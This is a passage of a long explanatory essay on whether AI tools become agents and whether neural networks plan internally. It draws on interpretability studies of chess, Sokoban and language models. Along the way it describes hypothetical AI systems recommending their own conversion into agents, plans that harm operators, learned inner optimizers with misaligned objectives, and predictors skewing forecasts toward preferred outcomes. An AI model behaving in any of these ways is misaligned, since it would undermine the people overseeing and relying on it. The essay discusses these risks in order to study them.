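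A user who reads "take the neighbour's equipment" can refuse, so the argument also needs the premise that people can't reliably recognize harmful plans. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cure for cancer, when nobody can verify that the protein will fold as promised. Asking for reasons may not help, since the chess program Deep Blue, for example, could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of positions.

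*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a partly fictionalized dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth. It argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values, which are too complicated for a simple criterion of success to capture. It suggests that someone who asked for 100 plans would find far fewer good ones than the 50 or so that people may imagine.

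How much this matters depends on the share of harmless plans. Suppose a reviewer approves every harmless plan and 1% of harmful ones. If half of all plans are harmless, 99% of the approved plans are harmless. If only one plan in 1,000 is harmless, about 9% of the approved plans are. The dialogue gives no way to estimate the share for a real task.

Ngo objected in the comments that the same reasoning would apply to winning a chess game, where it is clearly wrong. He listed harder tasks, including founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should count as dangerous. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on a task's difficulty and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo accepted this but asked why the threshold for danger shouldn't be at tasks half as difficult, or ten times as difficult.

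Yudkowsky agrees that some tasks are safer. He told Ngo that a system could plausibly become superhuman at proving theorems without being an agent, and that he would choose this approach if a machine-checkable proof could save the world. He is less hopeful about science, because it requires hypotheses about the real world and because designing an experiment is a kind of planning.

In his best reply, Ngo described a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it outputs a plan that would succeed if the description were true, which seems different from trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner makes sense and would be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and he pointed out that a plan that kills the planner's operators in a hypothetical world might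 also kill them in the real one. A user could also make the planner dangerous, without changing it internally, by entering a description of the actual world.

This concession matters because a planner that treats every question as hypothetical has no reason to save a deception for a later question or to protect itself between questions. The remaining danger is in the plans it outputs, and people can reduce it by asking for plans they can check. The argument is therefore strong for plans nobody can evaluate, but weak for chess moves, proofs and routes, which people can check.

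Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, gives a different reply under his pen name, TurnTrout. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for example by how many diamonds they are expected to produce. An actor trained to get high scores will look for plans that the grader overrates. He attributes this problem to the design rather than to any intrinsic difficulty of alignment. If he is right, developers should avoid systems that search for whatever scores highest, such as Karnofsky's tool.

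A pure predictor becomes part of a planning loop when a user asks it for the chance of success of 1,000 plans and adopts the plan with the highest estimate. The user and the predictor have then run a search together, which doesn't happen when the user only asks whether a bridge is safe. Suppose every plan actually has a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 82%. The user has chosen the plan that the predictor overestimated most, even though the predictor has no hidden goal. Similarly, a user who picks the plan with the lowest estimated harm can end up with one whose harm the predictor underestimated.

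### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong made a separate argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. A highly intelligent tool is itself one of the most effective resources, so a good plan would use it. If it could achieve more by acting than by answering questions, the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal.

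Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want anything to make this recommendation, which follows from ranking plans by their results. The recommendation also may not be explicit, because a complicated plan could convert the tool as a side effect or copy its software into an agent. A plan could even leave the tool unchanged and arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice. *Tools versus agents* had suggested this earlier, on the grounds that almost any plan works better if the tool oversees it.

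In the gathering problem, suppose a person has 20 steps but needs two for each action, one to consult the solver and one to act. That leaves ten actions, which yield at most 14 units. If the person spends one step connecting the solver directly to the controls, 19 steps remain. Three go to gathering and 16 to equipped work, for a total of 32 units, so a solver with this action on its list will recommend it.

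However, a tool can make such a recommendation only if the action is among the options it considers. One commenter replied to Armstrong that this requires the tool to represent itself and possible changes to itself. A route finder considers only roads, so it will never suggest that the driver buy a self-driving car. But a tool that doesn't represent itself might recommend a plan that accidentally destroys it. It is also hard to keep a language model from representing itself, because it can read about AI systems and how people use them.

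Another commenter proposed limiting the task, arguing that a tool that has to make a million paperclips and stop shouldn't create an agent that keeps making them. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits the tool but not the processes its plan starts. The instruction would also have to restrict the plan's lasting effects, which is a separate unsolved problem.

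Armstrong acknowledged that he could easily construct a toy case in which the argument holds, and that the real question was how far it generalizes. The argument seems more convincing as a prediction about ordinary advice than as a story about a tool escaping. Users can reject an open recommendation to automate a task, but many will accept it because it is good advice.

The argument doesn't apply directly to a pure predictor, which doesn't rank plans. But someone can ask whether an agent would reach a goal faster, and if it would, an honest predictor will answer yes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) suggests that a public version of LawZero's predictor should refuse questions about how agents behave, mainly to prevent misuse. This rule would block some such questions, but it would also stop the public from using the predictor to anticipate what agents will do.

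### Why competition may favour agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will replace tools because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The economic part of the argument is that users want results more than advice. A driver wants to reach a destination, and directions only partly meet that need. Relying on a person also slows a system down. Gwern notes that if a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-speed trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

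Better tools increase the incentive to remove the human check. Suppose software takes nine hours to prepare a proposal and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the check would save a tenth of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 1.09 hours, and the check accounts for 92% of it. Removing the check would then make the process about 12 times faster.

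The person may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so a company trying to build a better tool could end up with something like an agent.

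These pressures apply to both planning tools and pure predictors, since both leave a person to act. But they can be resisted. The calculation about time leaves out the harm that a reviewer prevents by catching mistakes, which can be enormous in a hospital or a power grid. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, and lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an opposing view. Drexler argued that tools for narrow fields would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

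Gwern's claim about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. The set of possible agents therefore includes the possible tools, and

$$\max_{\text{agents}} \text{performance} \;\ge\; \max_{\text{tools}} \text{performance}.$$

Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Even then, the inequality allows a tie. It compares the best possible systems, which may be very different from what a developer can train on a given budget, and it does not account for safety.

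A system that chooses its own examples can learn more from each one. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 has a label, "no" below an unknown threshold and "yes" above it. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels at random points, but only ten if the system always tests the middle of the remaining interval. In simple problems like this one, choosing the data can reduce the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

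Sometimes a fixed dataset doesn't contain the necessary information. Random movements of a robot arm will almost never grip an object, so a system that only studies records of them has no successes to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, observe the result and improve. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns from records of them may not recognize those mistakes as bad.

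Many of the other examples concern choices inside a computation, such as which part of an input to examine closely, how long to keep computing and how fast to adjust the network during training. A predictor can make these choices without a goal for the outside world, and consequence-invariant training allows them if developers judge the choices by how well the predictor fits a fixed dataset. Gwern replies that only a series of layers separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system can do more with each layer it controls. This is true, but a developer can let a network control its own attention without giving it an internet connection.

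A broader reply is that tools and agents can specialize. Training a large static model to predict text is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. In the chatbots of the early 2020s, this prediction training used almost all of the training computation, and a relatively light adjustment then turned the predictor into a chatbot. Developers could build useful agents in the same way, with most of the intelligence in a model that isn't an agent.

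This weakens Gwern's claim that a system has to be an agent to be highly intelligent. It doesn't show that the adjustment contributes little, since a small share of the computation can produce a large share of an ability. The use of reinforcement learning in models such as DeepSeek-R1 also makes the early chatbots a less reliable guide. The reply does little to reassure anyone who wants to keep planning and action apart, because if an agent is a powerful predictor with a light addition, people can turn a predictor into an agent with little extra computation.

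LawZero's design suggests an answer to the examples about choosing data. Its Scientist AI has no drive to resolve uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. Ordinary code can choose the experiment. In the threshold problem, a few lines of code that always test the point where the predictor's probability is closest to 50% would need only about ten labels, and nobody would have to train the predictor on the results of its own actions.

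The approach works well when people can write down what makes an experiment informative. It is much less promising for the robot arm, because nobody can write a short rule for a long sequence of finely adjusted movements. Developers would then have to train the component that acts, which brings back the problem of inspecting its goals. Fornasiere and colleagues also point out that scaffolding can easily give goals to a language model that had none when it was only a predictor, and LawZero controls only the scaffolds it writes.

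### A stock of unused planning ability

If people will eventually build agents, keeping planning models separate until then might make the change to agents more sudden. Suppose developers spend years improving models at forecasting and planning without giving them goals. The first competent agents could then consult those models. They would skip the period in which an agent had no more influence than an ordinary person with poor judgement, and people would lose the chance to learn from its failures. The unused ability is a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers become powerful long before anyone writes software that fully uses them.

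Suppose, for illustration, that AI planning ability doubles every year. If the first agents arrive after two years, they start with four times today's ability. If a ban holds them back for six years and then collapses, they start with 64 times today's ability. Planning ability grows with or without the ban, but the ban prevents people from gaining experience with weaker agents first.

The argument applies differently to planning tools and predictors. An agent can carry out a planning tool's answers directly. If it has only a predictor, it has to propose plans itself and ask what each would lead to, as in the search through 1,000 plans. Yudkowsky notes that whoever runs a search program such as DeepMind's MuZero, which plans in games, can make it search more deeply, whereas GPT-3, a plain predictor, had no such option. Written reasoning has since given language models something similar, because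 longer reasoning leaves room for more search.

One policy would be to restrict agents and keep developing useful tools. The opposite policy would be to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. This would bring forward the systems people are worried about, in exchange for a smoother transition that may not happen.

The same reasoning casts doubt on some safety research. Suppose a method for understanding language models raises their planning from slightly below human level to slightly above it. People gain little from this, because they could already plan at about that level, but a future agent that plans badly gains a lot. On this view, the research helps most if developers can also apply it to the agent. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because people can use better forecasts to prepare for agents, and a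 method that reveals planning in a language model might also reveal it in an agent built from that model.

The overhang argument also requires the separation to last long enough for unused planning ability to build up. Less of it builds up when companies add planning loops to each new model, as many already do. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to a long pause on agents while planning models keep improving, and it has less force against a pause that also covers those models.

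It also assumes that little else is needed once the planning ability exists. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo doubted this because a system trained on tasks that last a few hours might reason very well and still forget what it was doing after a week, having never been trained to keep track of a task for that long. Adding a loop to such a system would produce an agent that soon lost track of its task. In reply, Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension but said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

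## Whether networks without a search routine learn to plan internally

A network can learn to search even when the developer leaves the search routine out of the system's code. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. They hypothesize that the network it finds may also be an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the network. LawZero's argument assumes that such inner optimizers are rare among accurate predictors.

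The gathering problem shows why training might favour such a network. The table for one version has forty entries. If training covers 1,000 versions with different equipment and payoffs, the network must either store 40,000 entries or learn the short method that produces them all. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks and limited network size to make training more likely to produce the method.

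They also argued that the learned objective could differ from the one used in training. If gathering equipment always increased total output during training, a network that searched for ways to collect equipment would score as well as one that searched for ways to produce output. The two networks would behave differently only in a run too short for the equipment to increase total output. Most experiments so far test whether networks search at all, and reveal much less about the objective of any such search.

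### Telling a planner from a stored table

Good performance doesn't show that a network plans, because the device with the stored table acts exactly like a planner as long as its model of the world is right. Researchers therefore examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

One common tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from the network's activations, such as the action the network will take two steps later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but that is weak evidence of planning. For example, the stored-table device has access to the state and the clock. Someone with the table could use these to work out all ten of the device's actions, but the device itself only ever looks up the next one.

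Interventions, in which researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes, give stronger evidence. Suppose they could alter the solver's intermediate calculations so that fully equipped work appeared to yield 0.5 units instead of 2. With ten steps left, the solver would switch its first action from gathering to working, because that choice depends on the predicted payoff of later steps. In the stored-table device, changing the entry for the fifth step has no effect on the first. If changing the representation of a later step alters a network's present action in the way planning would predict, the network probably isn't just looking up its actions.

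Interventions can also give misleading results. A large artificial change may put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its output then reveals little about how it normally works. Comparing the change's effect with that of random changes of similar size helps to rule this out.

### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess after learning from a program that searches. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those estimates. The largest version had 270 million weights.

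A program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain this, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues describe this as playing without explicit search because no program explores the opponent's replies. However, the program around the network generates all the legal moves and compares their predicted values, so it runs a search one move deep. It's less clear what happens inside the network. With the number of weights held constant, networks with eight or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with two or four solved at most 55%. More layers would give a network room to calculate ahead step by step,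 but would also let it recognize more complicated patterns.

When the network was winning easily, it sometimes switched between different ways to win and ended up with a draw. This may not be a failure to plan, because even a perfect solver could do the same if it scored every forced win as 100% and had no discount factor to make it prefer quicker wins.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a different chess network, the one in the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but they studied the network without search. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square.

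"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero's network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and the player's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the square where the rook gives checkmate should affect whether it plays the knight move.

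The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on each puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. In one of the later layers, patching the destination of the follow-up move reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square they had altered and the destination of the first move, would on average have lowered 50% only to 37%.

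They also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified the follow-up move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

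These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, although the most distant ones were faint. Cruz also reports that damaging the representation of one good line often made the network choose another. This is closer to search, but two pattern detectors that favor different moves could produce a similar result.

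Even when a network looks ahead correctly, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the Leela network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network output a different one. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from concepts associated with safe play, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

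In 97% of these cases, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. A few lines of code comparing the two estimates would have corrected the choice. Judging the network only by its moves would therefore underestimate what it can compute, but an auditor who found the look-ahead might wrongly assume that it determines the output.

### Watching a plan form in Sokoban

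Bush and colleagues present fuller evidence of planning in Sokoban, where a player must push four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Their agent learned by *model-free* reinforcement learning, so it had no separate world model. Its network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

The researchers guessed that the network might represent a plan by recording, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Small probes could read both directions from the network's activations for that square, far more accurately than probes given only the board. The directions they read, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

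They could then watch these routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the network first marked a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving its network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes became better predictions of its later actions.

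To test for a causal effect, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to indicate that it would never enter the squares on the short route and would start along the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. A similar intervention made the agent push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

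The Sokoban network therefore has internal plans that affect what it does. The evidence that it also evaluates those plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples such as the blocked route. Sokoban also suits the method unusually well, since both the board and the network's activations form a grid. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from another type of network and from a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Their interventions changed the agent's route to the targets, but they didn't test for a hidden goal, so the results don't show what the agent would do if its objective differed from the reward.

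### Rhymes and articles

Language models produce words instead of moves, so researchers look for tasks in which a later word restricts an earlier one. In a rhyming couplet, for example, a writer may need to decide on the last word of the second line before writing the rest of that line.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with such a couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) explains why this looked like planning. Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already contained *features*, or patterns that represent particular concepts, for both "rabbit" and "habit". When Lindsey's team suppressed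 the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".

However, a model can write a good rhyme without planning it ahead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so it apparently chose the rhyme only at the end of the line.

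*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines internal planning in language models by two conditions. *Forward planning* requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word. *Backward planning* requires the same representation to influence the words leading up to that later word. The paper illustrates the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it could predict "is" without knowing which city comes next, so this would be forward planning only.

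To test for both, they gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to write "an" before the noun. They compared five models from the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest was reliable, choosing "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

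Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features representing the planned noun. When they switched off these features where a model had correctly predicted "an", the probability of "an" fell. When they boosted the features to five times their normal strength where a model had failed to predict "an", the probability rose sharply. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so those models already had part of the mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models predicted by default.

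When the researchers boosted the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the noun's features work partly through other features that select the article, and not only through a direct link that may exist without any planning because "accountant" and "an" often appear together. The idea that the models treat "an accountant" as a single unit doesn't fit a second task, which involved sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" before "1", and the two hardly form a unit. Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

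The planned word in these tasks comes immediately after the word it influences, so the tasks involve very little looking ahead. The couplets required looking further ahead. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, about 40% of the model's second lines ended with the new rhyme.

The intermediate words changed too, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. With the new sound still boosted, the model was about as likely to reach that rhyme from its original words as from the changed ones. It therefore planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. Near the end of a line, it usually took the right sound from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, it seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

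### Information that is present and information that is used

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can be misleading on its own. The paper studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The signal was stronger in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would.

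They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. In every other model the change had little or no effect, although replacing the activations at the last word of the first line often did switch the rhyme. Those models apparently kept attending to that word. A probe could detect the rhyme information at the line break, but the models didn't rely on it.

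In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five components that copy information from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The result shows where the model stores the rhyme, but Ma and Rui didn't test whether the model chooses the intermediate words to suit that rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen require for backward planning. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in this way, because the model with 70 billion weights didn't.

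A study's conclusion can therefore depend on how it defines planning. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning if information about upcoming text can be decoded from its activations. They found that, at a paragraph break, the activations of a model with 3 billion weights revealed about as much about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens would. This is useful for predicting what a model will write. But a model that can only count upwards in twos would also meet the definition, since its next several numbers are easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen use this example to argue that evidence of planning has to be causal.

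Probes still take less work than interventions and can show researchers where to intervene. But a failed probe doesn't rule out a plan, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't detect. Interventions have the same weakness, since researchers can only change representations they have already found. In Sokoban, researchers correctly guessed what form the plan would take. A plan to mislead a user might have no equally obvious form, in which case nobody would know which activations to change.

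### Planning a sentence and planning in the world

If Claude 3.5 Haiku chose between "rabbit" and "habit" by predicting which would make a better line, it ran a small search in which the candidate actions were words, the predicted results were more words, and the goal was a line that rhymed and made sense. To plan over outcomes in the world, a model would also have to predict how people or machines would respond to its text and then choose its words to get a particular response. None of these experiments on language models tested whether a model does this.

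Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing articles ("a" or "an") and writing couplets, so a model that can plan for one may not be able to plan for the other. They conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, depending on how often a task appears in training and how much planning reduces the model's errors. A model that learns this way could plan many kinds of sentences without having a general planner that it could apply to other goals.

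The boundary is less clear in code. Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for a program to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains the factor $(n+2)$. The feature for this "2" was already active before the model wrote the formula's first bracket. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a program without the formula, which failed the tests. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

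A model that chooses a later line of a program before writing the first line is also planning, in a limited way, what a computer running it will do. If a scaffold runs everything the model writes, an ability that developed for completing text can directly affect files and accounts.

These results probably understate what the strongest current systems can do. The open models in these studies are much less capable, and outside researchers can't run the same interventions on the leading systems because the companies that build them don't generally release the weights. Models can also plan in their written reasoning, which these studies of internal planning don't measure.

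### Learning from reward and learning from prediction

Unlike the Sokoban agent, the Scientist AI would not learn from rewards. The questions for that proposal are whether training on prediction can also produce internal planning and, if so, what that planning would do.

The Leela network falls between networks trained to win and networks trained to predict. Jenner and colleagues report that the version they studied was trained to reproduce the results of searches that an earlier version had run. The earlier version produced the training games by searching for winning moves, but the new network learned by matching the recorded results. Predicting a planner's choices was therefore enough for the network to learn to look ahead.

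Training on ordinary text may also be enough for a network to learn to plan. Nainani and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B, one trained only to predict text and the other trained further to follow instructions. The first version also planned on some programming tasks, although less effectively. The researchers conclude that the further training refined the planning rather than created it. This evidence comes from one small model on simple programs, but it makes it hard to argue that prediction alone can't lead to planning.

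Prediction may still encourage planning less strongly than reward does, because during pretraining a model always receives the correct earlier words, whatever it predicted. If it fails to predict "an", it is penalized for that word but is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model that generates its own sentence has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore hypothesize, but don't test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more than pretraining does.

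The depth of planning also depends on how the training examples are arranged. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies how many steps ahead a network can learn to plan before it writes anything. When the training data mixes easy problems with harder ones, even small transformers can learn to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Networks that have to discover the whole method from difficult problems alone, including large pretrained models, learn to plan far fewer steps ahead. The limit seems to come more from the training than from the network's design.

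Records of many different agents would include simple decisions as well as long plans, much like the runs of different lengths in the gathering problem. A developer who trains a predictor on such records could therefore unintentionally give it a good series of lessons in planning.

Even so, planning can play a different role in a predictor. Suppose that after a particular sentence, 70% of writers continue with "an accountant" and 30% with "a bookkeeper". The best prediction gives "an" a probability of 70%. To calculate this, the model has to represent the possible nouns before it predicts the article, so strengthening its representation of "accountant" should make "an" more likely. The same result could come from a model that only forecasts what writers will say or from one that favours the consequences of writing about an accountant, and the experiments with articles and rhymes don't distinguish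 between the two.

### An experiment for pure predictors

To find out whether a pure predictor becomes goal-directed, researchers would have to train one from random weights, scoring it only on how well it predicts a fixed set of records. An existing chatbot wouldn't do, because its developers have usually trained it on people's ratings of its answers. The records could describe thousands of agents in different versions of the gathering problem, with different horizons and equipment. Training would then strongly favor learning how planners behave.

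The researchers would first check whether the network plans internally. They could find its representation of how productive the equipment is and lower that value until the equipment is no longer worth getting. The network's forecast should then switch from the agent gathering to the agent working, as backward induction would predict. This switch would show that the network can simulate a planner.

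They would then have to test whether its answers depend on the effects those answers would have. They could adapt the earlier example, in which the evidence supports a forecast of 70% but publishing a forecast of 90% or higher would lead a supplier to provide free equipment. In one version, the supplier would respond to a forecast that high by giving the equipment to a second agent elsewhere. In another, it would respond by taking away the second agent's equipment. Neither response would affect the first agent, so an honest predictor should answer 70% both times.

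If the network's forecasts averaged 74% when a high forecast led to a gift and 66% when it led to a loss, the network might be favouring the second agent, or it might have learned a harmless association between gifts and gathering. The researchers could distinguish these by switching off its representation of what publication would cause while leaving the mention of gifts intact. If the gap closed, the predicted consequences were influencing the answer.

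The test would also need a network that is known to steer. The researchers could train a copy on the same records and then reward it whenever its published forecasts benefited the second agent. If their methods found no gap in that copy, they would have little reason to trust the same result in the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues propose searching many independently trained predictors for dangerous ones. This experiment would add to that search a test of why an answer changes. Their claim that a predictor can model planners without becoming one would gain support if the experiment found planning without any dependence on consequences. If several independently trained predictors did show such a dependence, that would be strong evidence against relying on prediction training alone to keep goals out.

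A negative result would cover only the effects the researchers tested, and it would be weak evidence about larger networks. Among the Qwen-3 models, only the one with 14 billion weights reliably chose the right article, so researchers who had stopped at 1.7 billion could easily have concluded that such models don't plan. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment at several sizes, with networks large enough to pass the first test.

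## How much it takes to turn planning knowledge into planning

A network that works out a good action doesn't always take it. The Leela chess network sometimes found a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then played a quiet move. The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often a model works out the right action and how often it takes it. A wide gap that is hard to close would make a model that knows a lot about planning safer than its answers suggest. But if a few lines of code can close the gap, anyone can put back a planning loop that a developer has removed.

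### Calculating one button and pressing another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with a multi-armed bandit problem. A model faces several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. At each press, it can choose the button with the best record for a decent reward now, or try another button that might turn out to be better.

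A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. At press number $t$ it gives each button $a$ the score

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

and presses the button with the highest score. $Q_t(a)$ is the button's average payment so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the model has pressed it, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly the rule favours buttons with a short record. An untried button counts as infinitely promising, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

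Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 20. The red button has given an average reward of 0.60 over 16 presses, and the blue one 0.50 over 4 presses. Red scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and blue scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93, so the rule selects blue despite its lower average. If that press gives no reward, blue's score drops to 0.79 and the rule selects red again. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates a proof that the total reward lost by following this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of presses, and that no method can achieve slower growth in the long run.

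Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to write out the rule, calculate each button's score and then choose. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, and 87% were correct. In 64% of those cases the model then took the *greedy* action, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. It pressed the button it had calculated to be best only about a quarter of the time.

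Under this definition, a greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is still untried. Most of the wide gap therefore came from the model calculating that an untried button had the highest score, then pressing a familiar one anyway. Stronger wording in the prompt made little difference. But when a very simple program made the model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB.

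Greediness has an effect similar to a short horizon, and in the gathering problem it would keep a model from ever gathering. But nobody chose this limit, and developers who want a more useful model have a strong reason to remove it through training.

Schmied and colleagues did this with two smaller versions of the model, using reinforcement learning. After training, the version with 2 billion weights tried 12 percentage points more of the available buttons, and both versions lost less reward. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the smaller version's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. They didn't train the largest model, so there is no result after training to compare with its 64%.

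The bandit task also requires less than planning. UCB scores each button by its past record and doesn't predict what will follow from pressing it, so a model that fails to apply UCB is failing to follow a rule it has just written down. A model has more ways to fail at a task with delayed effects.

### Stronger models running a warehouse

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four much newer models on such a task. Each model managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. It could not directly see six changing conditions, including demand, the state of a port and the health of a supplier. Every week it read a dashboard of noisy signs of these conditions, wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. Sea freight cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 and arrived the next week, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20. A manager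 who recognized a problem early could therefore deal with it cheaply.

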